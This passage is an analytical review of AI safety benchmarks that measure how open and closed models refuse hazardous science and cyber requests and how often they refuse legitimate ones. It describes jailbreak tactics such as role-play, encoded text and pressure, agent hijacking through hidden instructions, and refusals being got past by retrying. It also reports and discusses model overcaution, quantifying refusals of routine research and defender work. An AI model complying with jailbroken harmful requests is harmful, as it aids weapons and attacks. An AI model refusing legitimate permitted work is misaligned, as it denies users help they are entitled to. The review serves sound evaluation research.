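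These questions are more uniformly technical than those in *SoSBench*, and the researchers don't describe selecting questions because small models answered them. Their criticism of *SoSBench* for selecting requests with small open models is fair. They also criticize it for applying "jailbreak wrappers" to its requests, but this is mistaken because Jiang and colleagues used jailbreaks only in a separate experiment.

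R1 refused 53.7% of the hazardous questions, and Llama-3.1-70B refused 17.7%. R1's answers were more harmful when it did answer, with an average harm score of 2.895 compared with Llama's 2.208. Since a refusal scores zero, the average over all questions is

overall harm = (1 − share refused) × (average harm of the answers given)

For R1 this gives (1 − 0.537) × 2.895, or about 1.34, and for Llama (1 − 0.177) × 2.208, or about 1.82. The published overall scores are almost the same, at 1.331 and 1.818. R1 scores as safer overall because its extra refusals outweigh its more harmful answers.

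The absolute scores don't quite fit the published formula, so they warrant some caution. R1's average ratings for executability and net-new risk were 2.629 and 1.871. Even if every question had the top hazard level of 5, its average score could not exceed 5 × 4.5 / 8, or 2.81, but the reported score is 2.895. Llama's limit is 2.15, but its reported score is 2.208. The averages may cover different sets of answers, or the researchers may have calculated the scores differently. R1 had higher ratings than Llama on both components, so the ranking of their answers does not depend on the formula.

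R1's answers may be more harmful than Llama's simply because R1 knows more science. In the Shanghai tests, R1-0528 answered 69.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B answered 45.0%. The two models' harmfulness averages also cover different requests, because R1 answered fewer than half of the requests and Llama answered more than four-fifths. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both models answered.

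*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) measured the functional risk of biological sequences that 32 models produced, and it also found almost no correlation between that risk and how often a model refused. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet their risk rates were 24.1% and 24.4%. A model's ability to generate valid biological material predicted risk much better. However, the models that refused more than 90% of requests were all low-risk, so refusals do reduce risk when a model refuses often enough.

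The refusal rates of 53.7% and 17.7% are the relevant figures for judging refusal data. They reverse the order in *SoSBench*, where R1 did worse than every Llama model in the main comparison. The choice of versions may partly explain this. *SciHazard* tested an older 70B Llama model, and in the Shanghai test R1-0528 also refused more *SoSBench* requests than that model did.

### Refusing a subject or a purpose

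*SciHazard* includes 600 harmless questions that reuse the high-risk terms from hazardous ones but ask about defense, detection or emergency treatment. R1 refused 54.7% of these, which makes its 53.7% refusal rate on hazardous questions less impressive. Weidener and Brkić ranked models by Youden's J, which is the share of hazardous questions refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a model that refuses at random scores about zero.

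| Model | Hazardous refused | Harmless refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.4% | 21.8% | 52.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.7% | 20.3% | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.7% | 6.8% | 10.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.5% | 10.7% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 54.7% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | −7.2 |

R1 was no more likely to refuse a question about misusing a substance than one about treating its victims. It probably reacted to the hazardous terms that both kinds of question contain. Random refusal is a worse explanation, since a model that refused at random would not have answered most *SoSBench* requests. R1 seems to have reacted to specialist vocabulary about half the time, which counts against the idea that it recognizes only crude language. But it could not distinguish harmful purposes from legitimate ones. If Li and colleagues used a hosted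 version of R1, a keyword filter around the model could have produced the same pattern.

The open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, a newer model, did far better. It refused more hazardous questions than R1 and fewer than half as many harmless ones, so open weights don't prevent a developer from teaching a model to distinguish between the two. GPT-5.4 scored below zero, but the measure is a poor fit for this model. Its answers to hazardous questions had the lowest average harm of any standard model in the test, which suggests that it often responded without giving dangerous help. GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-70B refused nearly the same share of hazardous questions, so a test that counted only refusals would rate them about equally safe.

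*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that models which refused more red-team biology tasks also refused more routine ones. The red-team tasks avoided obvious warning terms but still contained technical language that a filter might recognize. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on expert-worded requests by making it refuse technical biology in general. A test can't distinguish this from a real improvement unless it also includes harmless questions on the same subjects.

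R1 also refused less often inside research agents, programs that have a model plan searches and write up what it finds, than when it received questions directly. Li and colleagues tested it in two such agents. Its refusal rate on hazardous questions fell from 53.7% to 25.8% in one and to 12.1% in the other. Its refusal rate on harmless questions fell from 54.7% to zero in both.

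## Results on prompts written by specialists, and how far the tests agree

Some testers have specialists write the prompts. The company Scale AI employed people who are skilled at tricking language models, while the makers of a biology test recruited scientists. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on Scale AI's prompts than any other model tested. The ranking of the other models changes from test to test, partly because some tests use jailbreaks and others don't.

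### FORTRESS

Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, tested 26 models on 500 harmful prompts: 180 on CBRN weapons and explosives, 132 on political violence and terrorism, and 188 on crime and fraud. The Scale AI team left out offensive cyber operations, where harmful help is hard to separate from legitimate work.

Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, such as a request for historical information. Each harmful prompt also has its own four to seven yes/no questions about whether an answer contains particular harmful content. Three models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) vote on each question. An answer's harm score is the percentage of questions that get a majority of yes votes, and a tested model's average risk score is its mean harm score over all 500 prompts.

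The average risk score combines how often a model answers with how much harmful content its answers contain, so it is not an attack success rate. A model scores 50 if it answers half the prompts fully and refuses the rest, or if it answers every prompt but leaves out half of the harmful content.

The judges agreed with people 89% of the time, although the team had already discarded the 60 sets of questions with the lowest agreement. Some questions also seem to have counted a missing safety warning as harmful, since Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) adjusted the questions to exclude such omissions when they extended the test to Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*.

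The table gives the results for open-weight models. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Average risk score | Risk score, CBRN and explosives | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless CBRN and explosives prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 77.24 | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 61.83 | 1.00% | 1.11% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 61.83 | 2.40% | 1.67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.51 | 51.81 | 2.60% | 2.78% |
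| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 49.38 | 1.20% | 0.56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.89 | 44.52 | 5.00% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 23.33 | 5.00% | 4.44% |

R1 had the highest risk score of all 26 models. The paper's abstract gives R1's over-refusal rate as 0.06%, but that would be less than one prompt out of 500. The tables give 0.60%, or three prompts.

Llama 3.1 405B had a risk score of 22.60, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini. It refused 25 harmless prompts, so part of its low score may come from general caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but refused 109 harmless prompts. Small differences in over-refusal, such as between 0.60% and 1.20%, are unreliable because the model that identified refusals was only about 95% accurate.

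Knight and colleagues also calculated a score of 89.0 for an attacker who could use the most harmful answer from any of the 26 models, which is 11 points above R1's score. Someone with R1 would therefore have gained little from access to the other models. Strong refusals in closed models offer limited protection when an open-weight model answers most of the same prompts.

### Skill at jailbreaks and knowledge of science

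Most of the people who wrote the FORTRESS prompts were not scientists. Their listed backgrounds include literature, journalism and political science, though some had experience in chemistry, medicine, biology or explosives. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers lack the deep subject knowledge that real malicious actors have.

FORTRESS mostly measures robustness to jailbreaks, because jailbreaking was its red-teamers' main skill. In March and April 2025 they tried prompts on models from several developers and revised them until one worked, using techniques such as role-play, encoded text and invented conversation history.

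Lee and colleagues combined 739 tasks from FORTRESS with 496 new ones and reduced every prompt to one or two sentences that stated the harmful request without a jailbreak. On average, the 14 models tested complied with only 9.6% of these requests. Five of the models were open, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4. The open models may have complied more often than the overall average, but jailbreaks account for much of the difficulty of the original prompts.

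Lee and colleagues also examined cases in which a model responded safely to a prompt in one language or national setting but harmfully to a version in another. In about a third of those with visible reasoning, the model identified the trick but complied anyway. More examples of harmful requests might not fix such failures, because the model had already recognized the problem.

In FORTRESS, tactics based on psychological pressure and social engineering worked best, and changes to the style of the text worked worst. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their CBRN test, where role-play succeeded far more often than disguised text. The two teams used different prompts and judges, which makes their agreement more convincing.

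The way the red-teamers developed the prompts could have biased the ranking. Lee and colleagues report that models gave less harmful answers when the same jailbreak prompts were in Korean, lowering risk scores by about 10 points on average. Without the jailbreaks, the open models gave more harmful answers in Korean than in English. The researchers suggest that the prompts had become partly specialized to English and to the US models used to refine them. This should have made FORTRESS harder for US models than for R1, which the red-teamers did not use. R1 still did worst, so this bias can't explain its score.

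### Newer models on the leaderboard

The current leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, ranks 96 entries on a larger set of more than 1,010 prompts, about half of them unpublished. R1 is still last, with a risk score of 74.39, and Llama 3.1 405B scores 20.61. The older Qwen 2.5 72B scores 56.43, while the newer Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max score 18.65 and 21.25, close to Claude Fable 5.2 at 15.60. Some Chinese developers' models have become much more robust to these prompts, but the leaderboard doesn't show which models have open weights.

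Some of the improvement may come from models learning to refuse the 500 public prompts, which have been available to download since 2025. If a model refused all of those but still scored 40 on the unpublished ones, its overall score would be about 20. Separate scores for the two sets would show whether this happened.

The leaderboard's treatment of filters also favors hosted models. If a provider's filter blocks a harmful prompt, the model gets a harm score of zero, and blocking a harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A service that blocked every prompt would get a perfect score on both measures. The results for new models may reflect their hosts' filters more than what someone would get by running the weights.

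### Biology tasks with hidden hazards

For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, 14 life-science specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, which can open files and use analysis tools. Sixty-one are routine tasks adapted from published research, and the other 46 are fictional red-team tasks with a concealed hazard. For example, a request to produce a protein may look ordinary until the agent analyzes an attached file and finds that the protein is a toxin.

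The test has no open-weight results because all 16 configurations used closed models. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which were constructed threats. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. The gap widened as the biological material in the tasks became more dangerous, at least up to the third of four biosafety levels.

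This result depends partly on the wording of the tasks. The routine tasks contain many words that sound dangerous, while the specialists wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious ones. The test shows that current safeguards react strongly to wording, but not whether they would still refuse routine work more often if both kinds of task sounded equally alarming. Testing that would also require routine tasks in neutral language and threats in alarming language.

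Most of the refusals came from providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of attempts at routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. The 4% is a minimum, because the blocked requests never reached the model.

When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do them. But in one GPT-5.5 configuration, the model itself also refused 20% of routine tasks under this framing. Asking a model to look for danger seems to have increased both correct detections and false alarms. The researchers call the improvement preliminary because the filters left few tasks for the models to judge.

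Models can do better when the clues are in the request itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' biology skills, includes a task that involves evading the screening of DNA orders, with a prompt worded to conceal this purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. So an expert-worded request can trigger a refusal even when its aim is unstated. The attached file in a *BioSecBench-Refusal* task is harder to screen because the model has to analyze the data before it can find the hazard.

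### Over-refusal in biology and chemistry

Weidener and Brkić give more useful results for open-weight models. Their benign prompts ask for ordinary design work on human proteins. The dual-use prompts ask for similar work on toxins or on proteins from dangerous organisms, and give a legitimate research context. A separate set of 15 prompts asks for help with an explicitly harmful goal and states no protective purpose, so a model should refuse all of them.

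| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Explicitly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Nemotron, from Nvidia, refused most of the explicitly harmful prompts and almost none of the benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, so its perfect score on harmful prompts isn't evidence that it can tell them from benign ones. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B rarely refused anything, which makes them convenient for biologists but also for people with harmful aims. The last column is less precise than the others because it covers only 15 prompts, each sent five times.

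A higher refusal rate does not always make a model safer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of benign prompts, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6, but both versions refused every dual-use prompt. The increase affected legitimate research without improving results on the dual-use prompts, which were of greatest concern.

These rates also depend on the instructions that precede the question. Weidener and Brkić told every model to act as a helpful research assistant and answer as completely as possible. They then tested five models on 36 of the prompts with four other instructions. Refusal rates varied across the instructions by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from companies other than Anthropic, including R1. A ranking based on one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

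There is less evidence on chemistry. FORTRESS includes harmless chemistry prompts, but its main results combine them with biology, nuclear subjects and explosives. Li and colleagues also combine chemistry with 11 other disciplines in their main *SciHazard* results. On SciHazard, Kimi K2.5 refused 15.3% of the harmless questions and 34.3% of the hazardous ones, a much more moderate pattern than Kimi K2.6's in biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions but only 54.5% of the hazardous ones.

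### How the Llama models change places

Six models have results from both FORTRESS and *SoSBench*, whose scientific requests contain no jailbreaks. Lower scores are safer on both tests.

| Model | FORTRESS risk score | SoSBench violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 19.57 | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 58.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.89 | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.51 | 54.5% |
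| GPT-4.1 | 57.18 | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 84.9% |

The two tests rank the same models best and worst of the six, and they put 11 of the 15 possible pairs in the same order. Three of the other four pairs include Llama 3.1 405B, which looks far safer than Llama 3.3 70B in FORTRESS but slightly less safe in SoSBench.

The difference between coverage and robustness probably explains much of this. Maverick refused many scientific requests when asked directly, but role-play got past most of its refusals in Kumar and colleagues' CBRN test, so its worse results on prompts that use role-play are unsurprising. Llama 3.1 405B may be the opposite, with better resistance to these particular jailbreaks but gaps in what it refuses when asked directly.

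Despite the low FORTRESS score of Llama 3.1 405B, Cisco's automated search found a working jailbreak for 96% of its requests to the model. FORTRESS uses fixed prompts that people refined on other models, while Cisco's program could keep revising each prompt until it worked. The FORTRESS score suggests that jailbreaks refined on other models often fail on Llama 3.1 405B, but it doesn't mean that a persistent attacker would fail.

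Scoring could also contribute to the reversal. Suppose Model A refuses 50 of 100 prompts and gives fully harmful answers to the others, while Model B refuses only 10 but includes a third of the harmful content in each answer. FORTRESS would give A a risk score of 50 and B a score of 30, so it would rank B as safer. A test that counted any harmful answer as a violation would rank A as safer, with a violation rate of 50% compared with 90% for B. The published averages don't show whether Llama 3.1 405B resembles Model B.

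### Why DeepSeek-R1 sometimes looks safer than Llama

R1 did worse than the 70B Llama models on FORTRESS and *SoSBench* but refused more requests on several other tests. The Llama version appears in brackets.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 70B | Safer on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS risk score | 78.05 | 46.98 (3.1) | Llama |
| SoSBench violation rate | 84.9% | 54.5% (3.3) | Llama |
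| SoSBench chemistry refusals, with R1-0528 | 61.0% | 51.4% (3.1) | R1 |
| SoSBench biology refusals, with R1-0528 | 50.4% | 38.7% (3.1) | R1 |
| SciHazard refusals | 53.7% | 17.7% (3.1) | R1 |
| Refusals of explicitly harmful biology prompts | 14.7% | 1.3% (3.3) | R1 |
| Refusals of toxin-design prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% (3.3) | Neither |

Scoring alone can't explain the reversal between FORTRESS and *SciHazard*. If a refusal scores zero, R1 could have refused at most about 22% of the FORTRESS prompts, but it refused more than half of the hazardous *SciHazard* questions. A higher rate on FORTRESS would make its average of 78.05 impossible. R1 must therefore have behaved differently in the two tests, whether because of the prompts, the version of the model or a filter around it.

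The best-supported explanation is that the studies used different versions of R1. R1 did worse than the Llama models in Jiang and colleagues' *SoSBench* results, but the updated R1-0528 refused more requests from the same test than Llama 3.1 70B did. The ranking can therefore change even on the same test, although the two studies scored answers differently. Li and colleagues call their model only "DeepSeek-R1". If they used the update, its refusal rate would be close to what Shanghai AI Lab found.

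A host's filter could also have raised R1's refusal rate in *SciHazard*. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* used R1's downloaded weights, and the model refused none of 631 requests to design toxin proteins, so dangerous vocabulary alone was not enough to make it refuse. However, those requests were also for a different kind of help, and that difference could matter as much as the absence of a filter. Running both versions of R1 from their weights on the same *SciHazard* questions would help separate these explanations.

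Llama 3.3 70B also refused none of the toxin requests. Its responses contained a plausible protein that software predicted to be toxic 12.7% of the time, compared with 21.9% for R1, but better refusal training does not explain this difference.

### Agreement on broader tests

R1 did worse than Llama 4 Maverick in FORTRESS, *SoSBench* and two broader collections of tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports scores of 0.48 for R1 and 0.71 for Maverick on a test based on government rules and company policies, where 1 is the safest possible score. The open-weight Qwen3 235B scored 0.79, higher than Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74, so open weights don't necessarily mean weak refusals.

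The institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) combines several tests, and the differences between them matter more than the average. R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench, compared with Maverick's 0.66. But the two models scored almost the same on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly harmful requests (R1 0.98, Maverick 0.99), and on Anthropic's public red-team conversations (R1 0.96, Maverick 0.98).

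R1 scored near-perfectly on the Anthropic data and poorly on HarmBench, as we would expect if its refusal training resembled the early public datasets. The scores are weak evidence of such training, because the Anthropic conversations may be easier to answer safely. Many concern discrimination or bullying, where a model can give a harmless reply without recognizing any specialist hazard.

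## Results on cyber requests: stated malice and ordinary professional tasks

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often need the same help. For example, a security team might run a port scanner to find open entry points on its network and close them, and a criminal could use the same program to find a way in. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) contrasts this with most areas of AI safety, where few people who ask for dangerous details have a good reason, so refusing by default does little harm. Most people who ask AI models for security help are developers, students and defenders.

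Refusing ordinary professional cyber requests can hinder defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defense, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.

The wording of a cyber request may be the only sign of its purpose. Scale AI left offensive cyber out of FORTRESS for a related reason. CAISI tested offensive cyber both with requests that stated a malicious purpose and with professional tasks that did not.

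### CAISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, three weeks after Z.ai released the model. Its 30 malicious requests were single messages about planning attacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), committing sabotage and evading defenses. Language models judged whether each answer fully complied.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, both with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. GLM-5.2 therefore appears much more robust, although the two tests used different requests.

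Tests with public jailbreaks may overstate this robustness, because Z.ai could have trained the model against them. CAISI found a possible sign of this in a separate test of agent hijacking, in which attackers hide instructions in emails or documents to take over a model's work. Public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. But when CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds than the closed US models, though more than the other open-weight models. CAISI did not run a similar search for new jailbreaks in its cyber test.

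For the professional tasks, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model works as an agent and receives a vulnerable version of the program and the patch for the flaw. It has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI checked for refusals on 10 of these tasks, with up to 300 turns each.

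GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate is wide, from 0% to 28%. All 10 tasks also concern the same piece of software, so the model might behave differently on other kinds of cyber work.

CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber offense when a request has no overtly malicious framing. This is correct, but framing may not be the only reason the two tests' results differ, because one used single messages and the other used long agent tasks. DeepSeek-R1 refused far fewer *SciHazard* questions inside research agents than when asked directly, and GLM-5.2 may also refuse less as an agent. CAISI could test this by adding a malicious purpose to the 10 agent tasks.

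### Biology questions and the US models' filters

GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison.

CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards on, and in *BioSecBench-Refusal* such filters accounted for most of the refusals. CAISI's result therefore shows that the public can get more information about sensitive biology from GLM-5.2 than from the US services, but it doesn't show that Z.ai's refusal training is worse.

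CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the US models with the system-level safeguards turned off. It could measure the difference directly by sending the biology questions to those versions and counting how many they refuse.

### Other open-weight models

Few official reports contain comparable results. CAISI (2026) measured only capability and cost in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and political censorship.

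UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated corporate network. But the assessment has no test with stated malice, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3 refuses openly malicious requests.

Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused every unaltered harmful request, including those about cyberattacks. AISI found that it refused professional cyber tasks only occasionally, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart). AISI got past these refusals by retrying the same task a few times.

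| Model | Requests with stated malice | Professional cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Refused most | Refused none of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Refused all | Refused occasionally |
| Kimi K3 | Not reported | Safeguards did not stop it |

V4-Pro seems to follow the same pattern as GLM-5.2. However, Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service and AISI did not, so a filter on that service could explain part of the difference.

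The Next Web's article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a separate evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. The cyber result agrees with CAISI's finding on the model.

Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, which cover eight kinds of attacker capability and use 20 tactics to get a model to cooperate. Oathout and colleagues report that the worst model, which was open-weight, gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The 44% reflects both poor coverage and poor robustness, because many of the prompts apply some kind of pressure. Scale AI sells red-teaming services, and its article does not name the open-weight model.

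These refusal rates measure how often a model declines a request, not how well it can carry one out. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Safeguards stopped neither model from attempting such tasks, so the gap reflects Kimi K3's greater skill. The distinction will matter more if developers start to limit what their models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model may fail an exploit task because it lacks the skill, even if it never refuses.

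### Llama and legitimate security questions

Independent tests of Llama on cyber requests are scarcer. The most useful one, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), measures over-refusal using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose.

| Model | Legitimate prompts refused |
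|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |

Llama was the most useful of the three to defenders, but a low refusal rate on legitimate prompts doesn't show whether a model refuses malicious ones. A model with no refusal training would refuse almost none of either. The comparison also covers only models from 2024.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted existing prompts by keyword, so the groups also contain different tasks. Their analysis suggests keywords are only part of the explanation. A program that predicted refusals from only attack-related words and claims of authorization scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used a numerical summary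 of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83. The models were probably reacting to how closely a prompt resembled harmful requests in general.

The models refused prompts that mentioned authorization more often (21.8%) than those that did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, its refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of this drop could be chance if they retried only the refused prompts, since AISI found that repeating a task can be enough to get past a refusal.

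### Two explanations for GLM-5.2's behavior

GLM-5.2 may have learned to refuse requests that sound malicious without learning which kinds of help are dangerous. That would be a failure of generalization, which critics of crude refusal data would expect. Alternatively, Z.ai may have chosen to allow exploit development because security researchers do it every day. In that case, the model did what its developer wanted, and any objection is to Z.ai's policy.

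The danger is also more obvious in ExploitBench than in the scientific tests. A model may answer a question about an obscure toxin because it doesn't recognize the danger. But ExploitBench tasks openly consist of building an exploit, so GLM-5.2 can hardly have missed what it was making, even though the tasks have no malicious purpose. The zero refusals are therefore weak evidence that specialist vocabulary keeps the model from recognizing harm.

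To separate the two explanations, testers would have to vary the purpose of a request independently of how malicious it sounds.

| Request | If the model reacts to malicious wording | If it follows a policy of allowing legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose, malicious wording | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful purpose, clear only from technical details | Answers | Refuses |
| Legitimate purpose, malicious-sounding wording | Refuses | Answers |
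| Legitimate purpose, neutral wording | Answers | Answers |

CAISI's malicious requests belong in the first row, and its ExploitBench tasks are closest to the last. Both explanations predict the same behavior in those two rows, so CAISI's results can't distinguish between them. Requests from the two middle rows would be informative, as long as testers used the same format for every request and ran the model without a filter.

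### Evidence from the middle rows

Campbell and colleagues' results are relevant to the third row. The models they tested refused many legitimate prompts that resembled attacks, as we would expect if the models were reacting to wording.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, found failures in both middle rows. They gave eight models tasks on harmless practice sites with real-looking addresses and on realistic versions of government, healthcare, power and transportation websites. They think models should always refuse to attack the realistic versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what they wanted, refusing every task on the harmless sites and none on the realistic ones.

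Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the tasks on realistic sites, including Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron Super 120B. Across all eight, only 18 of 800 attempts ended with a model refusing because of what it found on the site. Nemotron struggled to use its tools, so its results partly reflect weak agent skills.

Failure to recognize a real target doesn't explain most of this compliance. In a harder set of tasks, the researchers asked the models to plan a security assessment of a real website without attacking it, and later asked whether the site looked real. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the site as real 95% of the time but had refused none of the tasks. Planning an assessment is less harmful than attacking, so some of the compliance may be reasonable. But the results suggest that better recognition of danger would not be enough to make models refuse.

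Neither study tested GLM-5.2. The closest evidence for the GLM family comes from biology, where Weidener and Brkić found that the earlier GLM-5 refused most explicitly harmful prompts but few dual-use prompts that gave a legitimate research context. GLM refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on stated purpose in biology as well, which a policy about cybersecurity alone would not explain. Z.ai could have a similar policy for both subjects, or its refusal training could have the same weakness in both.

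Z.ai's later statements support the policy explanation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said that these controls were meant to distinguish harmful activity from bug fixing, cybersecurity teaching and authorized testing. The statements show that Z.ai had considered this distinction by August 2026, but they don't show that it had trained GLM-5.2 to make it. Some of the new controls are system-level safeguards, not refusal training.

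### Where models draw the line

*CyberDualEval* measures how a model's willingness changes as a task gets closer to a usable attack. It contains 430 tasks based on known software flaws, each in three separate parts. The model has to explain the flaw, then demonstrate it, then build a working exploit.

Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would take less work to turn into an attack. Saebo and colleagues counted levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky. They also counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. To check the scale, they had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempt 27 exploits with and without a level-4 demonstration. It succeeded on 26 with one and 15 without.

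Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. They completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks for which the researchers could verify success, nearly the same as the 62% to 68% they completed of the safe tasks.

A model trained under a careful dual-use policy would probably become more reluctant somewhere between explaining a flaw and building an exploit. The open-weight models show little sign of this. Their behavior fits either a very permissive policy or a lack of refusal training for this kind of work. It fits less well with refusing whatever sounds technical or dangerous, since they also helped with finished exploits.

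Experts don't always agree on what counts as risky. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings for the same demonstration, the two experts agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82% of the time. The exploit tasks also involve known flaws and no unauthorized target, so many security professionals might object to calling all of them risky.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that models should judge requests by their technical content instead of their stated intent. Their framework weighs how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex the action is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This approach has a clear advantage over a policy that depends on stated malice, because attackers can hide their intent.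 But it would lead a model to refuse some honest professionals, since their requests can have the same content as an attacker's.

Scale AI's red team uses a method that could help test GLM-5.2. The team writes four versions of a prompt for each topic and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Graders score the purpose of a prompt before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent prompt look malicious.

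Z.ai's training examples would be more direct evidence. If they include exploit-development tasks with full answers, the company probably meant to allow this work. If the cyber examples are mostly crude requests paired with refusals, GLM-5.2 may never have been taught where a professional task becomes dangerous.

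## What training on public refusal data achieves

The refusal data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 is public, unlike GLM-5.2's, so their test results are direct evidence of what training on public data can achieve. In its developers' tests, Tülu 3 refuses nearly all plainly worded harmful requests and resists most jailbreaks. Those tests didn't include expert-worded requests, so how it handles them is unknown.

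### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 on standard safety tests

Lambert and colleagues ran six safety tests on Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which started from the same pretrained weights. A higher score means the model refused more harmful requests. On XSTest and the WildJailbreak test, models also score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B |
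|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 94.7 | 80.6 | 97.8 |
| WildGuard test | 86.2 | 98.5 | 81.3 | 98.9 |
| WildJailbreak test | 65.6 | 78.8 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
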